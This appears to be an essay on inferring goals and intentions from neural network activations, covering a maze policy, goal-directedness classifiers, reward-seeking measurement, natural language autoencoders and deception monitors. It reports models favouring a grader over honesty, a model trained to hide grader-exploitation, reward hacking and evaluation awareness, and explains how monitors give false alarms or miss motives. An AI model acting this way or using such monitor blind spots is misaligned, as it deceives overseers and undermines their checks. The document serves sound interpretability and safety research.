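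An intervention can change a system's behavior without changing its goal. Chalmers is willing to say that a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target temperature as its goal, in a thin sense that doesn't require a mind. Warming the sensor and turning the dial can both switch the heating off, but only turning the dial changes the goal. Writing a false cheese position into channel 55 is like warming the sensor, because the mouse goes somewhere else but may still be looking for cheese.

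The maze network may have no equivalent of the dial. Chalmers distinguishes currently active attitudes, which a network would hold in its activations, from standing ones, which it would hold in its weights. Since training never required the mouse to switch between goals, its tendency to seek cheese could lie in the weights that connect the cheese channels to its moves. The network would then be like a thermostat whose target temperature is fixed by its wiring, and a search of the activations for a "goal feature" would find nothing even though the network had a goal.

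### Information, use and error

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a property of its input:

- **information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **use:** the network uses this information to perform its task.
- **misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations to be wrong about the property.

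The first two criteria correspond closely to "encodes" and "uses". The third allows representations to explain failures. Harding's example is a language model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb, which makes sense only if activations can misrepresent a word. Harding expects different theories of representation to adapt the criteria, and doesn't present them as a complete definition.

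Not everyone uses the third criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers it redundant for its own purposes. But we still need some account of error. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that, on the philosopher Fred Dretske's definition, a state can carry only true information. If representing something only meant carrying information in this sense, a network could never misrepresent anything.

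The cheese channels probably meet all three criteria, because the edits that gave them a false position show what an error would do. A naturally occurring error would be better evidence, because it wouldn't require pushing the activations outside their normal range. An example would be a yellow object that activated the channels and drew the mouse away from the cheese.

Meeting these criteria doesn't make the channels a goal, because a belief can meet them equally well. Errors can help distinguish the two. If a room is at 15 degrees, a thermostat sensor that reads 20 is wrong, but a dial set to 20 is not, and the heating comes on to warm the room. If the cheese channels mark a square that has no cheese, they are wrong in the same way as the sensor.

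### Can a classifier recognise goal-directedness?

Instead of looking for a particular goal, Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to recognise policies that pursue any goal. They reason that a policy has to look far ahead if its reward is sparse, meaning that only a few states pay anything. One of their definitions compares how likely a policy π is to result from sparse rewards and from dense ones, which give a random reward for every state:

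G(π) = P(π | sparse) / P(π | dense)

These probabilities are hard to calculate, so a classifier is trained on equal numbers of policies of both kinds. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a sparse reward, then G = p / (1 − p). For p = 0.9, G is 9.

To test the idea on activations, the researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, on maths problems. Some copies learned from every token of each text and others from a single random token. They trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart by their activations, then tested it on copies trained on a different set of maths problems. It ranked the one-token copies as the most sparsely trained, followed by copies trained on ten tokens per text and then those trained on every token. Accuracy exceeded 70% for the densely trained copies.

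This shows that how a model was trained leaves a trace in its activations. The link to goals is much weaker, because predicting one random token doesn't obviously require more foresight than predicting all of them. A copy that learns from one token per text also gets much less information from each text, so the classifier may be detecting how much each copy learned. One could check this by training the copies until they had changed by the same amount. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the classifier may have picked up a quirk of fine-tuning.

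They tested classifiers that took a policy's list of actions as input, using a game in which a taxi delivers passengers. In one test they changed 70 to 80 of a policy's actions so that it got stuck in loops, but its rating hardly changed, when a measure of goal-directedness should have fallen. Even a reliable classifier of this kind couldn't show whether the mouse seeks the cheese or the corner, because a reward for reaching either one would be sparse.

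### Can anyone find a goal by looking inside?

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that there is an objective fact for such methods to measure. One of their arguments is that different networks can pursue the same goal in very different ways, which philosophers call multiple realisability. A probe that detects cheese-seeking in one network might therefore fail in another.

Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved separating two clouds of points. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. With enough networks to give a reliable result, the classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the choice of classifier could be to blame, but they conclude that goals are not directly encoded.

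The conclusion doesn't follow, because many different sets of weights can compute the same function. Suppose a network has one hidden unit that multiplies the input x by a, and its output multiplies the result by b. The weights (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both compute 6x, while (2, −3) and (−2, 3) both compute −6x. No weighted sum of a and b can separate the first pair from the second, but the product of a and b can, and so can running the networks on x = 1. Networks with more hidden units have many more equivalent sets of weights, and even a non-linear classifier may need far more than 1,000 examples to find the pattern.

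Each network's weights determine its outputs, so they must contain the information about what it does. The experiment shows only that these classifiers couldn't extract that information. If some networks had learned a function that solved both tasks, the tasks themselves would have made those networks impossible to tell apart.

Most of the research on policies involves reading activations within one network, which the experiment also doesn't test. Channel 55 is the same channel in every maze, so a probe trained on some mazes can work in others. Separately trained networks have no such common format. Xu and Rivera's classifier may have generalised because all their copies started from the same trained model and so shared a format. A fairer test of whether activations encode goals would use one network that pursues different goals in different episodes, and check whether a probe trained on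 some episodes can identify the goal in new ones.

A second argument is that goals depend partly on the outside world. A mouse might search for something yellow and reach cheese because nothing else in its world is yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard would say that the mouse can be directed towards cheese without representing it as cheese. This is a good reason to be careful when naming features. If the 11 channels respond to anything yellow, the network does not distinguish cheese from other yellow objects, and a description of the policy's goal has to mention what its mazes contain.

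The third argument is about how finely to specify a goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or food in general? Would it still go if it could eat the cheese only later? We can always add another distinction, so no experiment will produce a complete description. But experiments can rule some out. Placing the cheese away from the corner ruled out "always go to the corner" for this network, and that result holds even if we never learn whether the mouse would accept a different kind of cheese.

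Rajcic and Søgaard also describe research on mice whose neurons tracked how far the animal had progressed through a task. An animal with such neurons can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. They propose studying agents alongside other agents in realistic simulations and looking for signs of goal-directed behaviour, such as persistence. Researchers wouldn't have to define the goal first, but they would still need to test the agent's internals when two explanations predict the same behaviour in every simulation run so far.

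### The form and the meaning of a goal

Two networks may represent the same goal differently. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) offers a way to describe this. Linguists distinguish a sentence's form (its syntax) from its meaning (its semantics); an active and a passive sentence, for example, can mean the same thing. In reinforcement learning, Abel and Ho treat the reward function as the syntax of a goal and the preferences it expresses between policies as the semantics.

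Suppose one mouse gets a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. A second mouse gets the same reward, plus 1 for each step closer to the cheese and −1 for each step further away. If both start five steps from the cheese and future rewards aren't discounted, the second mouse's extra rewards add up to 5 by the time it arrives, whatever route it takes, so they don't change which policies are better. Without the penalty for stepping away, however, the second mouse could get more reward by walking back and forth.

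A network trained in this way might have a clear feature for "getting closer" and none for "at the cheese". On this account, it could still have the same goal as a network with the opposite pattern. Comparing their goals would require comparing how the two policies rank courses of action, which no single feature shows.

Abel and Ho also discuss a theorem that some preferences can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current situation. For example, suppose an agent passes through two rooms and may turn left or right, as long as it turns the same way in both. If turning left in both is better than turning left and then right, a left turn in the second room must earn more than a right turn. But if turning right in both is better than turning right and then left, a left turn in the second room must earn less. No rewards for the separate turns can satisfy both conditions, so a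 researcher who looked only for a reward-like number in the activations could miss such a preference.

Psychologists use a test to distinguish goals from habits. They make an outcome less valuable to a rat, or move water in a maze to a new place. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, they conclude that it was acting on a goal. If it keeps going, they conclude that it was following a habit. The maze network passes part of this test, because it often follows cheese to a new position. But its weights are fixed and it has no memory, so it can't learn that cheese has stopped being rewarding. The full test needs an agent that can learn during or between episodes.

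### Changing a belief to reveal a goal

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses language models' ability to learn that something has changed in value. During training, an automated grader scores the model's work. As long as the grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, a model whose goal is to do what they intend will behave like one whose goal is a high score, just as a policy that seeks cheese will behave like one that seeks the corner if the cheese is always there.

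The researchers separate the two goals by changing what the model believes. They fine-tune one copy on thousands of invented documents describing a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. A second copy reads documents with the preferences reversed. If R is the share of answers in the first style, the measure is

Δ = logit R(grader prefers it, users don't) − logit R(users prefer it, grader doesn't)

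where logit R is the log odds of R. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. Setting the two preferences against each other is essential. In earlier experiments with only one preference, models often assumed that everyone else wanted the same thing, so following the grader could have been an attempt to please the users.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method usually identified whom each version had been trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original model already favoured the grader, and the training had only partly changed this.

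They then tested versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different stages of a training run without safety training. One task made the model choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and completing its work. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Δ |
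|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it read any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing, so learning this didn't make it less honest. The large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. This is still evidence that its honesty depended on what it thought would earn a high score.

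Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the preference for the grader over others grew during training, while the preferences between users, leadership and European law changed little. If the preference for the grader grew because later versions learn more from documents, we would expect the other preferences to have grown as well.

The method measures behaviour, but it also tests an inner cause, because the model has to apply what it learned about the grader to a task where it chooses an action. It doesn't show whether the model pursues a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights. Activations could add evidence that the model represents the grader while it acts. Højmark and colleagues cite a result of this kind from Anthropic, in which steering Claude Fable 5 against a representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered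 its reward in training.

Writing a false cheese position into the maze network is a similar test, because it changes only the network's representation of where the cheese is. The mouse often followed false positions near its usual route to the corner, but not distant ones. By this test, the policy favors the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others.

### Evidence for and against a goal

The views also differ in which further findings would make "the policy has the goal of reaching the cheese" more or less plausible:

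| View or method | Would strengthen it | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | "It seeks cheese" predicts the mouse's routes in new kinds of maze | "It goes up and right unless cheese is near" predicts them better |
| MacDermott and colleagues' measure | A high score for cheese even when the cheese is far from the corner | A high score only where cheese and corner lie in the same direction |
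| Goals as inner causes, including Chalmers' account | An edit makes the mouse seek something else while the network still registers the cheese correctly | The move depends on a fixed response to each layout, and nothing inside relates it to reaching the cheese |
| Harding's criteria (for representing the cheese, which a goal of this kind may need) | Natural errors in the channels send the mouse to the wrong square | Natural errors in the channels make no difference to its route |
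| Xu and Rivera's classifier (for having any goal) | A high rating that falls when someone scrambles the policy's actions | A rating that depends only on the amount of training |
| Rajcic and Søgaard's simulations (for behaving as if it had the goal) | The mouse keeps trying to reach the cheese when obstacles or other mice get in its way | The pattern disappears outside the original mazes |
| Abel and Ho's account | A version that can learn stops going to the cheese soon after it stops being rewarding | It keeps going, as an animal with a habit would |
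| Højmark and colleagues' method | The mouse follows the registered cheese position when that leads away from the corner | It goes to the corner wherever it registers the cheese |

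## What goes wrong when activations are named after intentions?

A researcher can measure a feature correctly and still mislead readers with its name. Calling a feature "deception" implies that the model is trying to mislead someone, an implication avoided by neutral names such as "channel 55" in the maze network. Developers now use labels like "deception" in safety reports on language models, where the labels can affect what people conclude about a model's motives.

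### How a feature gets the name "deception"

To label a sparse autoencoder feature in a language model, researchers search a large collection of texts for the passages that activate it most. A person or another language model then describes what these passages have in common.

Suppose that a feature's top 20 passages come from crime novels, news reports about fraud, and emails that try to steal passwords. "Deception" is a reasonable label, but at least three kinds of feature could produce this list. The feature could respond to text about deceiving, to situations in which someone could easily be misled, or to any attempt to mislead, including the model's own. New texts can separate them:

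| What the model is doing | Feature for text about deceiving | Feature for situations that invite it | Feature for attempts to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurately summarising a novel about a swindler | Active | Silent | Silent |
| Admitting a mistake that nobody would have noticed | Silent | Active | Silent |
| Claiming to have run tests that it never ran | Silent | Active | Active |

A safety monitor needs the last kind of feature, but the top passages don't reliably show whether it has one. If people wrote nearly all the texts, those passages may include no case of the model itself deceiving anyone. Even if one in 1,000 of the strongest passages were such a case, a list of 20 would have only about a 2% chance of containing one. Testing whether the label predicts the feature's activity in more passages from the same collection doesn't help, because all three kinds of feature could pass.

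### Activations translated into sentences

A newer method has a language model describe each activation in free text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed it at Anthropic, and it produced some of the generated descriptions in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

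- The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a description of a few hundred tokens.
- The reconstructor reads only the description and outputs an estimate ĥ of the original activation.

Training reduces the error ‖h − ĥ‖². For the verbaliser this is reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer ĥ comes to h. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

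FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin by fine-tuning both parts on descriptions by Claude Opus 4.5, which is given a passage and guesses what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at that point. Opus is not given the activations, so the verbaliser starts by learning to imitate another model's guesses. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

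### Evidence that the descriptions are informative

In one successful case, descriptions of activations helped researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they then found such examples in the training data.

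The researchers also tested descriptions by editing them. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme for "grab it", the description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote it to be about a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the results. This worked about half the time, with the new line usually ending in "mouse" or "house".

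In another test, the user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference, which produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector. This is better evidence than the rhyme, because the edit didn't name the desired answer. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

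Both interventions show that the reconstructor can turn words into directions with roughly the expected effect. They are weaker evidence that the original description was complete or correct, because a direction can steer a model's behavior even if the model wasn't relying on it.

### Why a false description can reconstruct well

Suppose a model has just two activations, one for text about dogs and one for recipes. The verbaliser writes "recipe" for the dog activation and "dog" for the recipe activation. If the reconstructor learns to reverse the swap, reconstruction is perfect even though both descriptions are false.

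The same argument works for any number of descriptions. Let V be the verbaliser, R the reconstructor, and σ a fixed rule that exchanges descriptions with one another. If V′ applies σ to everything V writes, and R′ undoes σ before reading, then

R′(V′(h)) = R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The error is the same for every activation, so the reconstruction score can't distinguish the true descriptions from the swapped ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected reconstruction, which is evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording. But descriptions with consistently swapped meanings could also pass this test, because a word like "recipe" keeps its meaning when translated.

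In practice, training starts from mostly sensible guesses, which makes a complete swap unlikely. Another group of researchers tested how much depends on those guesses. They trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. One started from Claude's ordinary guesses, and the other from guesses that Claude had instructions to make false. They called a statement plausible if it was true of the passage, and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge this:

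| | Ordinary guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained afterwards | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible statements before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible statements afterwards | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder ended up reconstructing activations almost as well as the first, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Reinforcement learning also made the first autoencoder's statements less plausible.

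Part of the explanation may be that a few true details carry most of the information. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude usually quoted the passage's last word correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each guess reached 0.67. The false statements may also vary with the passage in a way the reconstructor can learn, as in the swap of dogs and recipes.

Training does remove some kinds of error. When the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every starting guess, it disappeared from the descriptions within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping to tell them apart. Training is less likely to remove a false statement that varies with the activation, because such a statement can help tell activations apart.

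Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, and the results may not carry over to larger ones. In the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of statements about a passage's theme were plausible, compared with 28% about named people or things and 24% about details. Yet it explained less of the variance (0.61) than either Qwen autoencoder, so better reconstruction wasn't associated with truer statements here either.

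All these percentages concern statements about the text, which anyone can check against the passage, unlike a statement such as "the model suspects a test". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, names false descriptions as the method's most important limitation. It advises reading for themes rather than single claims and seeking independent evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims which recur at several neighbouring tokens are more often true. They also warn that the verbaliser, being a language model, could infer things that the activation doesn't encode.

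### False alarms

A false alarm occurs when someone mistakes an innocent mechanism for an intention. In one test, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and told it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. The description of its activations at the answer referred to deception. Someone reading that description could easily conclude that the model had decided to hide the tool's result.

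Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to an output. Features for "ends in 91" had been active since the model processed the problem, and they outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" that came from the tool. The model had computed an answer in advance and relied on it more than on the tool. Because the references to deception appeared only at the answer itself, the researchers think the model detected the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive. It still failed to report the conflict, but a developer would fix overreliance on early answers differently from a tendency to lie.

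The ambiguity between a topic and an act also causes false alarms. The researchers used the descriptions to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions inside Anthropic, and both were conversations about designing tests.

Even a fairly accurate monitor gives mostly false alarms if the behaviour it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose a monitor goes off in 90% of sessions where a model deceives its user and in 1% of the others, and one session in 1,000 involves deception. In 100,000 sessions, it catches 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and raises 999 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct.

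### False reassurance

The opposite error is to treat an inactive "deception" feature as evidence of honesty. This is harder to notice than a false alarm, because nothing prompts anyone to investigate the session. To measure it, researchers need cases where they already know whether deception occurred.

In several responses in Anthropic's blackmail test, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote openly that it suspected a test, yet the generated descriptions of its activations showed this suspicion less often than the text did. One reason is that the researchers read only 50 random tokens from each response, which could be thousands of tokens long. If 1% of the tokens reveal the suspicion, a random sample of 50 will miss it about 60% of the time. But sampling isn't the whole explanation, because even the descriptions at tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

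In another case, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to seek high ratings from an automated grader and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor then had to find the motive behind the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, without seeing the training data. It succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in less than 3% without one, despite having other interpretability tools. Even with the autoencoder, an auditor who took a failed search as evidence of good motives would have been wrong at least 85% of the time.

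The auditors' sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for exploiting the grader, so someone looking for a feature with that name would have found nothing. The natural language autoencoder's output mentioned the grader when the researchers trained it on a layer just before the middle of the network, but not when they trained it on a layer two thirds of the way through. A monitor can therefore miss a motive by reading the wrong layer.

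The two cases show that these tools can miss a suspicion that the model has written down and a motive that researchers put there, but neither directly tests whether a feature labelled "deception" is active when a model lies.

### Lessons from research on apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares claims that AI models are "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers collected such examples without working out how often apt combinations would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

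Their criticism is mainly about studies of behaviour, but it also applies to activations. A striking description picked from thousands is an anecdote until someone counts how often similar descriptions appear when nothing is wrong. Training the verbaliser first on guesses about a model's thoughts could also encourage the kind of answer researchers hope to find, much like the trainers' prompting.

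Summerfield and colleagues object especially to the word "know". One study reported that models often know when they are being evaluated, because they could tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary use. Summerfield and colleagues reply that an image classifier can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. The word also appears in the title of Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026). Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a task's scoring, and built probes to detect it. The correlation makes the signal useful for catching cheating, but doesn't establish that the signal represents the behavior as cheating.

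Summerfield and colleagues count an agent as deceptive only if it misleads another with false information while privately representing the truth accurately. Activations could help establish whether the agent has that accurate representation. If a model claims that its tests passed, a probe for whether they passed would be more relevant than a feature labelled "deception". An intervention would still be needed to show that the model uses this information when it writes the claim.

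Summerfield and colleagues argue that we should assess evidence by the same standard however great the possible harm. The possible harm can still affect how we respond. A developer can set a monitor to go off on weak evidence and have someone investigate every alarm, without calling each one a deception.

### When intentional words earn their place

Summerfield and colleagues accept that intentional terms can sometimes reasonably describe what a model does. In the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance, one can defend such a term by showing that it leads to correct predictions. "Evaluation awareness" is the best example here, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested conditions that should increase or decrease it.

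A response counted as aware if the description of any of its 50 sampled tokens referred to a test. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.6 was aware in 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations with users. Steering towards a representation of being tested raised the rate, and steering away from it lowered the rate, in all six evaluations where this was tried. When the prompts of 11 evaluations were rewritten to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in every one, though several differences were small enough to be chance.

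The steering result is the least informative because the researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one the autoencoder takes as input, so the descriptions may simply reflect the added direction. The other two results could also mean only that the model recognises the format of a test. For example, one description that counted as awareness was "genre is 2024 LLM evaluation/benchmark context", which is about the text, not the model's own situation.

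"Awareness" would be a better term than "recognises the format" if it also predicted how the model behaves. In experiments on Claude Mythos Preview, subtracting test-related vectors moderately increased misbehaviour, which is some evidence that the term does predict behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use their measure only to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes anything.

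### How much now depends on these readings

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why the team now focuses on work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning may become less informative, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another is that investigations of misconduct often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

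Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. According to Lindsey, these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government body where Summerfield and colleagues work, warns more generally that many AI monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

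### Rules for wording

A reader should be able to tell from a sentence what the researchers measured. Each of these rules comes with a sentence that breaks it and a better version:

1. Say where a label came from. "The model's deception feature fired" becomes "A feature fired whose strongest examples were passages about fraud."
2. Attribute a generated description to the tool that wrote it. "Claude thought the scenario was a trap" becomes "A description generated from Claude's activations called the scenario constructed."
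3. Replace "knows" with what someone can detect. "The model knows that it is cheating" becomes "A probe on the model's activations can detect when it is cheating."
4. Choose a verb that matches the evidence. "The mouse wants the cheese" becomes "The policy uses the cheese's position to choose its moves."
5. Give the time of the signal before calling something a plan. "The model planned to hide the tool's result" becomes "The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer."
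6. Reserve "lied" for cases with evidence that the model encoded the truth. "The model lied about its tests" becomes "The model reported tests that it hadn't run, and nobody has checked whether its activations encoded this."
7. When a monitor finds nothing, say what it can miss. "The model didn't suspect a test" becomes "The monitor found no sign of suspicion in 50 tokens, but it sometimes misses suspicions that the model has written down."
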